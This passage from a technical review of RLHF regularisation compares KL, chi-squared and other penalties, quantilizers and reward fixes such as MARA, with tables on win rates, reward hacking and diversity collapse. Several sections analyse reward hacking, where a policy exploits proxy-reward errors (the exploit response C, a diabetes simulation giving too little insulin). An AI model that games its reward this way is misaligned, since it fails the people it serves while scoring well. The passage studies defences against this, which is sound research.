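The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the Reddit summarisation data, and GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the dataset for 512 prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
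| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

DPO collapsed at the smaller β, but χPO did not. At its best setting, χPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. The results therefore support the claim that χPO is more robust to a small β and long training, but not that its best model is better than DPO's.

Two features of the comparison favour χPO. At equal β, its policy stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence, so some of its robustness may come from a stronger penalty. Huang and colleagues also tuned two extra settings for χPO at each β, because large values of u can make training unstable. These were γ, the weight on log u, and α, the exponent in the term u^α that replaces u. They searched over α = ¼ and α = 1.

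The paper lists the chosen values of α as 1.25 and 2.00, which match that search only if they are the order of the divergence, 1 + α. On that reading, only one of the six rows (β = 0.05 with two passes) used a true chi-squared penalty, and the other five used the fourth root of u, which is milder. With γ = 0.1, the resulting score rises less than log u between u = 1 and u = 1,000, but more than twice as much as log u between u = 1 and u = 1,000,000. This suggests that a penalty can be milder than chi-squared and still prevent the collapse, provided it eventually grows faster than log u.

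### Penalising the states an agent reaches

Unlike a chatbot answering a single prompt, an agent acts many times, and each action affects the situations it meets later. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the chi-squared divergence to the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy encounters over time.

They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over what the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. To see what this correlation guarantees, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². Cauchy-Schwarz limits the shift in the remainder, so

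gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · 2D)]

where D compares the occupancy measures. (Their χ² is 2D.) The formula suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty on √(2D), with a weight of √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

In the three-response example, ρ is 0.92 and the recommended weight is 0.126. With that weight, the best policy answers B 93.5% of the time and C 6.5%. The formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.72, and the actual value is 0.87. But calculating ρ requires the true reward, so developers would have to estimate ρ from a sample of careful judgements.

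RLHF usually penalises differences between the actions of the trained policy and those of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee a gain in true reward over long tasks. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy increases with this drift because it depends on which states each policy visits.

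They trained policies in four realistic environments, with five seeds each, and in a small grid world. The table shows the median true reward at the best penalty weight for the four realistic environments, with the glucose and traffic scores in thousands.

| Penalty | Glucose | Pandemic policy | Traffic | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
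| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | n/a |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | n/a |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 16.37 |

In the glucose and pandemic environments, penalties on actions prevented disaster but barely improved on the reference policy. Penalising states and actions together, rather than actions alone, helped far more than changing KL to chi-squared. In single-turn RLHF, where the two placements are equivalent, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than KL's standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared worked over a wider range of penalty weights.

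The occupancy penalty is harder to compute because there is no known formula for how often an agent reaches a given state, whereas a language model outputs the probability of each token. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to distinguish the trained policy's states from the reference policy's, and use its output as an estimate of log u. The chi-squared penalty requires the exponential of that output, so an error of 1 changes the estimate of u by a factor of 2.7.

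### Quantilizers and hard caps

The strictest option is to forbid any response from becoming more than k times as likely as under the reference policy. For any harm that is never negative,

E_π[harm] = E_{π_ref}[u · harm] ≤ k · E_{π_ref}[harm]

The proof makes no assumptions about the size or variance of the harm, or about how the reward model goes wrong. If the reference policy is safe on average, the capped policy is at most k times as harmful.

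Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this principle to design an agent called a *quantilizer*. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as one describing what people tend to do. The cap k is 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that sampling from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility.

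In the three-response example, B and C make up exactly the top 10%, so a 0.1-quantilizer answers B 99% of the time and C 1%, with a true reward of 0.98. A cap of 4.83 gives a proxy reward of 0.49 and a true reward of 0.47, slightly above the 0.44 that the chi-squared penalty gives at the same proxy reward.

A cap of 10 on the probability ratio implies a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.30 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of at most 4.5. Limiting either divergence to those values does not cap the ratio at 10, and gives much weaker protection against a single rare response.

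| Limit | Highest probability for a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 | Highest probability if it gives it once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 10 | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| Chi-squared ≤ 4.5 | 9.6% | about 1 in 10,500 |
| KL ≤ 2.30 nats | 43% | 13% |

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, because each of the n draws has the same chance of being that response as a single draw from the reference policy. This cap is why best-of-3 has a higher true reward than the β = 1 policy at the same proxy reward.

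The bound on harm is useful only if the reference policy rarely causes harm that the reward function misses. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility, and in repeated games. Repetition matters for language models because a cap of 10 on each token's probability ratio still allows a ratio of up to 10¹⁰⁰ for a 100-token response. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole response or, for an agent, to the whole task.

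*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that observes a false reward in some states. Suppose the agent chooses at random among N states with an observed reward of at least δ, and q of them are corrupt and have a true reward of zero. Its average true reward is then at least δ(1 − q/N). With 10 corrupt states among 1,000 and δ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.89, whereas an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may go straight to a corrupt state. The paper's more general bound requires few assumptions, but it is weak because an agent may spend only a small part of its time in high-reward states.

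### The price of stricter penalties

Chi-squared penalties and caps limit good rare responses as much as bad ones. If the proxy score of 3 for C were correct, the chi-squared policy at β = 0.25 would still give C only 1.3% of the time, while the reverse-KL policy would give it 96% of the time. Both percentages are the same when the score is wrong, because neither penalty depends on the response's true quality.

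The guarantees also become weak at the distances that real training covers. The average of u is at least the exponential of the average of log u, so

1 + 2D ≥ exp(KL)

RLHF can move a policy 10 nats from its reference before true reward falls. At that distance, the chi-squared divergence is at least 11,000 and the coverage coefficient is at least 22,000. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound then allows the average error to shift by about 148 standard deviations, which rules out almost nothing. To keep the bound informative, developers would have to accept policies much closer to the reference.

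Longer responses make this worse because the coverage coefficient, 1 + 2D, multiplies across independent tokens, while KL divergences add. If each of 200 tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.025, the coverage coefficient of the response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few responses with huge ratios then make up most of the average, so an estimate from a small batch will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Clipping or smoothing u steadies training but weakens the penalty on those responses.

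Another way to deal with poor coverage is to collect new comparisons during training. If the policy starts to give Response C, labellers see it and the reward model learns its true value. In this online setting, reverse KL loses much of its theoretical disadvantage. Wu and colleagues' logarithmic bound covers both reverse KL and the mixed chi-squared penalty.

The bound grows so slowly because a penalised objective is flat near its maximum. A small error in the reward moves the policy slightly away from its optimum and lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. To reduce these errors, one of the two algorithms adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose rewards are most uncertain given the data. The other algorithm more often samples the responses whose probability is most sensitive to errors in the reward, and after T rounds its policy is within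 order 1/T of the optimum.

Like the team's simulations, these results compare a method only with its own penalised optimum. So does an offline result that Wu and colleagues cite, in which another team showed that KL-regularised learning can succeed with single-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues instead measure true reward without the penalty. On that measure, a β large enough to protect a KL-regularised policy can itself cause much of the loss.

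## Why the optimal policy loses diversity

Even with a perfect reward model, a policy that gives the same excellent response every time earns the same average reward as one that varies among several equally good responses. The two policies score differently only because of the KL penalty, which does little to preserve variety at the settings developers often use.

Diversity collapse can affect wording, methods or opinions. A model may phrase every answer alike, solve every problem the same way, or stop giving a response that 40% of people prefer. It can lose one kind of diversity and keep the others, so a diversity measurement is hard to interpret without knowing which metric was used.

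### What the measurements show

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuned models, but gave less varied output. It is the early study that later papers usually cite.

Newer results depend more on the metric. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues used GRPO and RLOO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real chatbot conversations with a learned reward model. RLOO compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt. They measured diversity on a separate set of creative prompts.

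| Model | Distinct word sequences | Semantic diversity | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| After GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| After RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

Wording became more varied, but semantic diversity, which compares numerical representations of the responses' meanings, fell by about 12%, or roughly two standard errors. The number of functionally distinct answers barely changed relative to its standard errors of about 0.25. Anyone who counted only word sequences would conclude that training had made the model more diverse. The starting model was already a chat model, so earlier training may have removed some of its diversity.

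For mathematics and code, researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, cites three studies from 2025 and 2026 in which RLVR raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k, sometimes below that of the original model. For example, a model that solves each of 100 problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. If training makes it solve 60 of them every time and the other 40 never, both figures become 60%. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, describes the evidence as showing that training mostly sharpens solutions the model already had and rarely discovers new ones.

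Pass@k measures variety in methods only indirectly. A model that solves each problem with one reliable method scores 100% at every k, and a model that outputs widely varied guesses can score well at large k by luck.

### Small reward gaps become large odds

GX-Chen and colleagues trace part of the loss of diversity to the exponential in the formula for the optimal policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other. This ratio is about 1.1 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a common setting, it is about 10⁴³.

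Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means labellers would choose the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time. A reward model trained on noisy comparisons could easily put the two responses in the wrong order. Yet at β = 0.01, the optimal policy would almost never give the lower-scoring response.

GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. With a small β, the trained policy collapsed onto the output with the highest reward. A larger β kept more of the high-reward outputs but also gave more probability to low-reward ones. An entropy bonus alone has the same problem, because its optimum contains the same exponential.

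This mechanism applies only when rewards vary among good responses, as a learned reward model's scores do. If a checker gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, there are no small reward differences among correct answers to magnify.

### Preference collapse

The same exponential can make the policy rarely give a response that a minority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer response X and 40% prefer Y. The Bradley-Terry model represents this split as a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy's odds of X over Y are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the 60–40 split. At β = 0.25 it gives X 84% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it gives X 98% of the time.

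The reference policy also adds a bias. If it gives X four times as often as Y, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives X six times as often, or 86% of the time. So the optimal policy matches people's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equally often, or if the biases from β and the reference policy cancel.

Xiao and colleagues analyse this bias in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They call the extreme case "preference collapse" and propose a penalty that makes the policy match the preferences. Exact matching requires each response's probability to be proportional to exp(r). The policy that meets this condition maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, with no reference policy.

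Whether a developer should want this depends on why labellers disagree. A 60–40 split over the tone of a poem may reflect two legitimate tastes, and a model that serves both groups should keep producing both tones. The same split over a historical date more likely means that 40% of the labellers were wrong. The Bradley-Terry model gives both cases the same reward gap.

Matching also works poorly when there are many mediocre responses. Suppose one response beats each of 1,000 others in 90% of comparisons. Its exp(r) is nine times each of theirs, so a policy that matches the preferences produces it 9 times in 1,009, or less than 1% of the time. In practice, something must still concentrate the policy on good text.

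### Equal rewards keep the reference policy's bias

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. If the reference policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, their odds at the optimum are 10 to 1 for every β. GX-Chen and colleagues give this preserved ratio as their other main explanation of collapse.

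However, a policy can keep a bias without losing diversity. Suppose the reference policy gives the common correct answer a probability of 0.10, the rarer one 0.01, and wrong answers the remaining 0.89. With a small β, the optimal policy gives the common correct answer 91% of the time and the rarer one 9% of the time. It favours the common answer because the reference policy already did, but the rarer answer is now nine times as likely as before training.

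With rewards of 0 and 1, the exact optimum raises the probability of every correct answer, and therefore pass@k for every k, on every prompt where the reference policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If pass@k falls below its original level, the trained model must have departed from the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states that the objective induces collapse regardless of the algorithm. The formula supports that claim for graded rewards and a small β, but for correct-or-incorrect rewards it explains only why training fails to add variety.

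### Collapse beyond the optimum

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that training can miss the exact optimum. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to generate a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. The exact optimum would keep the original model's odds between the two numbers, but across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model favoured, but not all did. The optimum doesn't depend on the seed, so it can't explain why different runs settled on different numbers.

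Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. They study a policy with a separate adjustable score for each outcome, trained by following the exact gradient of expected reward. Let p be an outcome's probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. The log odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

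p_i a_i − p_j a_j

An outcome that is already common gets a larger update than a rarer one with the same reward. Take the two correct answers at 0.10 and 0.01 again, with one wrong answer at 0.89. The common correct answer's score initially rises ten times as fast as the rarer one's. Solving the equations shows that the common answer is 26 times as likely as the rarer one by the time the policy is right half the time, and about 250 times as likely by the time it is right 99% of the time.

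Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable under expected reward and that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, but they derived it without a KL term. With the penalty included, the only stationary point that gives every answer some probability is the penalised optimum, where the odds are back at 10 to 1. The penalty therefore opposes the collapse, but its effect is weak when β is small, and a run may end long before the odds recover. The feedback also requires some outcomes to be worse than others, because if every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the expected update.

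In Dymetman's analysis of binary rewards, the policy can also lose diversity because the network may be unable to represent the optimum. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model, Dymetman's term for the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Among policies that are always correct, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference, log(1/A), where A is the reference policy's accuracy. With the two correct answers above, A is 0.11 and the divergence is 2.21 nats.

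He also derives the β that gives a chosen accuracy μ at the optimum:

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)

Reaching 90% accuracy requires a β of 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β therefore leads to different accuracies for different models and prompts, and Dymetman suggests that developers choose the target accuracy instead of β.

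Memorising one correct answer is much easier than producing the filtered model token by token, which requires each choice to account for which continuations will be correct. A policy's value under the objective is its accuracy minus β times its KL divergence, so if β is small enough, a slight advantage in accuracy from memorising outweighs any loss of variety.

Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is 93% accurate and, apart from its errors, nearly identical to the filtered model. A second is 98% accurate but gives the same response 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064, so if a network could represent only these two, training with β below that value would favour the less diverse one.

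He then trained a tiny model that generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, but the model generates the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model.

| β | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Probability spread over about 19 of the 27 sequences |
| 0.2 | 97% on three correct sequences, each repeating one token |
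| 0.1 | 97% on one sequence |
| 0.01 | 99.6% on one sequence |

The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. A model that always copies the previous token produces all three repeating sequences and is always correct. It can have a lower KL divergence from the reference than a model that produces only one, so it scores higher on the objective at every β above zero. The path training took must therefore have caused the final narrowing from three sequences to one.

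Dymetman found the same path dependence in a model that could represent the filtered model. Gradient ascent from the reference policy still collapsed when β was small, but starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests lowering β gradually, although a result from 27 sequences may not carry over to language models.

The constrained model was also less accurate when it was more diverse. The version closest to the filtered model in forward KL was correct only 39% of the time. Dymetman calls his conclusion about small β a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

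### Does a non-zero probability prevent collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang conclude in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the optimal policy cannot collapse, because it gives every response nonzero probability if the reference policy does.

But the effective number of responses is a better measure of diversity than the number with non-zero probability. It is the exponential of the entropy, and it equals N for a policy that gives N responses equally often. Suppose the reference policy gives 1,000 responses equally often, and one has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0.9. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's effective number is 999. At β = 0.01, it is 1.6, and the best response accounts for 96% of the output, although all 1,000 still have positive probability. The same paper notes that the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses as β goes to zero.

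The formula limits how much probability a response can lose, but this limit is useful only when β is large enough. If the rewards span a range R, no response's probability can fall below exp(−R/β) times its reference value. With rewards between 0 and 1, a response keeps at least 13.5% of its reference probability at β = 0.5. At β = 0.01, the minimum is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the reference probability, and a response at that minimum would never appear in practice.

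The guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum. Juneja and colleagues don't claim to find the equilibrium of their training game, and they note that gradient-based training may not reach it even though it exists. The runs that settled on a single number show that a trained model can end up far from the optimum.

### Changing the reward to equalise good answers

Weakening the penalty is an unreliable remedy for lost diversity. *SAGE* reports that it can raise pass@k but often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking or a lower pass@1. GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reward instead.

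Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), aims to give every good response the same probability. Two responses have equal probability at the optimum when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

The rarer response needs a higher reward to make up for its rarity. MARA sets a threshold for a good response and chooses as its anchor, z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards. Every response y above it gets the reward

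r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

When this goes into the formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) cancels. Every good response then has the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 under the reference policy, MARA adds β log 10 to the reward of the rarer one. At β = 0.01, this raises its reward only from 1 to 1.023, but changes the odds between the two answers at the optimum from 10:1 to 1:1. It also increases the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference from 2.21 to 2.76 nats.

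MARA picks the anchor from the current training batch, so it does not help with good responses that the policy never samples. When the number-generating model was trained with MARA, in many runs it learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often while still using the correct format. This happened with both forward and reverse KL.

The results on creative prompts were more mixed. MARA with reverse KL scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, against 1.28 for RLOO, and produced more distinct word sequences. But it had the lowest semantic diversity of all the models, at 0.186, and its 4.14 functionally distinct answers were within the error of RLOO's 3.88. MARA with forward KL scored 1.60 and gave 4.62 functionally distinct answers, so the evidence that MARA increased variety of meaning comes mainly from the forward-KL version.

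GX-Chen and colleagues also added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules. On two tasks, each with two quality thresholds, the combination found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules. The molecules' measured structural diversity stayed about the same.

Such results are expected because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual responses, regardless of which ones are alike. If one method of solving a problem has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, a policy that gives every wording the same probability will use the first method about 99% of the time.

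MARA also removes some of the penalty's protection against reward errors. With a threshold of 1 in the three-response example, MARA treats both B, the good response, and C, the exploit, as good. The optimum then gives them equal probability at every β, and their true rewards cancel to 0. Ordinary KL regularisation does better at β = 1, with a true reward of 0.21, and much worse at β = 0.25, with −0.93. MARA cancels the log-probability term that penalises rare responses, whether they are good answers or exploits.

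Sinha and colleagues propose a different correction, which divides each outcome's reward by the share of the sampled group that reached it, so that common outcomes no longer get larger updates. Without a KL penalty, the policy then stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version covered them all and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

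The correction requires a rule for which outcomes count as the same. If every distinct string were its own outcome, nearly every long text in a group would appear only once, and the correction would change almost nothing. Grouping texts by their final answer avoids this, but it doesn't preserve different methods of reaching the same answer.

### Weighting entropy and cross-entropy separately

Reverse KL has two parts, an entropy bonus and a cross-entropy term that contains the reference probabilities. Standard RLHF gives both parts the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues (2025) propose setting the two weights separately.

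Write h for the weight on entropy and c for the weight on cross-entropy. The objective is then

E_π[r] + h · entropy(π) + c · E_π[log π_ref]

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for an equivalent objective that adds an extra entropy bonus to the KL penalty. In terms of h and c, it is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(c/h) · exp(r(y)/h)

Raising h above c weakens both mechanisms in the formula. Dividing by a larger h reduces the effect of reward differences, and the exponent c/h flattens the reference policy. If c is half of h, the odds between the two correct answers fall from 10 to 1 to 3.2 to 1. With h = 0.1 and c = 0.01, two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and have a reward gap of 0.1 end up at odds of 2.7 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under ordinary KL at β = 0.01.

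Training with β = c and then sampling whole responses at a temperature of h/c gives the same policy. Sampling this way means raising each response's probability to the power c/h and normalising. Ordinary temperature sampling applies the temperature to one token at a time and generally gives a different distribution.

Flattening the reference policy also makes bad text more likely. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives one fluent response, and a trillion gibberish strings share a probability of one in a million, so each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. With c/h = 0.5, each string's weight rises to 10⁻⁹, and the trillion strings together outweigh the fluent response by 1,000 to 1 before the reward has any effect. The fluent response would need a reward advantage of 6.9h to be as likely as all the gibberish combined.

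## Whether other divergences preserve diversity

Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference policy gives approaches zero, so it seems like a remedy for lost diversity. Under reverse KL, a policy that always gives one response with a reference probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of only 0.69 nats. Textbooks therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution, such as one way of solving a problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to RLVR in *The Choice of Divergence* and argue that reverse KL in theory forces the policy onto a single high-probability solution.

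The formula for the optimal policy doesn't support that argument. Forward KL can still help in practice, but mostly because of how training runs.

### Equal rewards keep their odds under every f-divergence

For any f-divergence with a strictly convex f, the optimal probability ratio is u(y) = (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β), or zero if the penalty drops the response. The response enters this formula only through its reward, and λ is the same for every response to a prompt. Two responses with equal rewards therefore have equal ratios, and if both keep some probability,

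π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)

GX-Chen and colleagues gave this result for reverse KL, and changing f doesn't alter it.

A second proof uses only the convexity of f. If we pool the probability that a policy gives to all responses with the same reward, then redistribute it in proportion to their reference probabilities, the average reward stays the same. Each response's ratio of policy to reference probability becomes the pool's average ratio. Since f is convex, f of an average is at most the average of f, so the penalty can't rise. No f-divergence therefore favours raising the probability of the rarer of two equally rewarded responses relative to the more common one.

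When rewards are only 0 or 1, all correct answers share one ratio of policy probability to reference probability, and all wrong answers share another. For a given reference policy, accuracy therefore determines the rest of the policy. The earlier reference policy gives a common correct answer 10% probability, a rarer one 1% and wrong answers 89%. Reaching 90% accuracy requires a β of 0.23 under reverse KL, 0.11 under forward KL, 0.12 under chi-squared and 0.46 under Jensen-Shannon. All four penalties then produce the same policy, with 81.8% on the common correct answer, 8.2% on the rarer one and 10% on wrong answers.

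*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for both directions of KL and derives the accuracy μ at the optimum. For reverse KL, the result is Dymetman's formula in another form. For forward KL, if the reference policy is right with probability q, then

μ = ½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)]

With β = 0.2 for all prompts, accuracy on a prompt with q = 0.5 reaches 99% under reverse KL and 91% under forward KL, while accuracy on a prompt with q = 0.01 reaches 60% under reverse KL and 80% under forward KL. Forward KL could therefore raise pass@k on hard prompts without making the correct answers to any prompt more varied.

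### Where the choice could still matter

The penalties differ when good answers have unequal rewards, as they do under a learned or noisy reward model. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy gives the better one odds of 20 to 1 under forward KL and 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. To compare the penalties at equal strength, suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and we set β separately for each penalty so that both policies have an average reward of 0.9.

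| Penalty | β | Reward 1 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.455 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Forward KL | 0.225 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Reverse KL divides the probability more evenly between the two good responses, while forward KL leaves slightly more probability on the bad one. When the reference policy gives all its responses equal probability, reverse KL equals a constant minus the policy's entropy. The optimal policy under reverse KL therefore has the highest entropy possible at its average reward, so no other penalty can produce higher entropy at that reward.

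The textbook contrast between reverse and forward KL usually involves a model that can't represent the optimum. Suppose a model should produce the strings 11 and 22 equally often but has to choose its two digits independently. Minimising reverse KL to that target gives a model that always writes 11 or one that always writes 22. Minimising forward KL gives a model that writes all four strings equally often, so it covers both correct strings but is wrong half the time.

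In RLHF, however, the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not from an ideal set of answers. Suppose the reference policy writes all four strings equally often, and 11 and 22 each earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the best such model under forward KL writes one correct string 90% of the time and the other 0.3% of the time. Under reverse KL, it writes the other correct string about twice in a billion samples. Forward KL again keeps more variety at equal β, but its model is also less accurate. Raising β to 0.31 under reverse KL lowers accuracy to the same 90% and gives the same model as forward KL at β = 0.1.

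The better case for forward KL concerns training that stops before it reaches the optimum. Suppose that the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, as in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues. Following the gradient of the penalty changes the score of response y at these rates:

- forward KL: β (π_ref(y) − π(y))
- reverse KL: β π(y) (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − log u(y))

As π(y) approaches zero, the reverse-KL rate does too, so the penalty has little effect on very unlikely responses. The forward-KL rate approaches β π_ref(y). Suppose the policy above is 90% accurate, but the probability of its rarer correct answer has fallen to one in a million. If β is set to give 90% accuracy under each penalty, forward KL raises that answer's score about 450 times as fast. Both penalties lead back to odds of 10 to 1, but the recovery starts much sooner under forward KL.

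This advantage depends on where the training samples come from. The reference policy gives the rarer answer about once in 100 samples, so a training set drawn from it will regularly include that answer. The current policy gives it once in a million samples, so an estimate of forward KL from the policy's own samples will almost always miss it.

### Gains from replaying reference samples

Li, Zhou and colleagues propose DPH-RL, which trains on samples from the starting model. It first draws eight answers from that model for each training prompt. Prompts with at least six correct answers for Llama, or seven for Qwen, go into an easy set, and harder prompts go into a separate set. Training maximises reward with no penalty on the harder prompts. On the easy ones, it minimises a divergence from the starting model, using that model's stored correct answers. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised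 training on those answers, which the paper describes as a form of experience replay.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset called BIRD to write database queries in SQL. They tested the models on BIRD, on a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | BIRD, one answer | BIRD pass@16 | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
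|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL with replay | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon with replay | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the task used for training, forward and reverse KL have the same pass@16 score, and both score below the starting model. Forward KL does better than reverse KL on the other tasks. These results are good evidence that replay reduces forgetting, but weaker evidence that it makes the answers to a given question more varied.

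A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Average pass@k over seven test sets was 70.4% with forward KL, 68.0% with reverse KL and 65.4% before training. Nearly all of the difference between the two penalties comes from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the forward-KL model solved five more of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. The differences on the other five test sets nearly cancel out.

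One test did measure variety directly. The researchers built a model that answers SQL questions in five styles, trained it further, and drew 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most answers used a single style, while forward KL preserved the styles much better. The exact optimum of the reverse-KL objective can't explain that collapse. If the reward depends only on correctness, the optimum increases one style's share relative to another's by at most the ratio of their success rates. For example, a style that is right 90% of the time gains at most 1.5-fold on one that is right 60% of the time.

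These comparisons change more than the divergence. The reverse-KL runs apply the penalty to every prompt, using the policy's own samples, and also train for reward on the easy prompts. Li, Zhou and colleagues say that their reverse-KL runs follow the standard GRPO implementation. If those runs differentiated the usual k3 estimator, the penalty's gradient at each token was already that of forward KL, and the experiment would then mainly compare policy samples with reference samples.

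Another set of runs kept the replay and changed only the divergence. These runs used α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, all with a penalty weight of 0.01. The second column below gives −u f′(u), the factor that multiplies ∇log π for a stored answer. It measures how strongly training raises the probability of an answer when that probability has fallen to a hundredth of its reference value.

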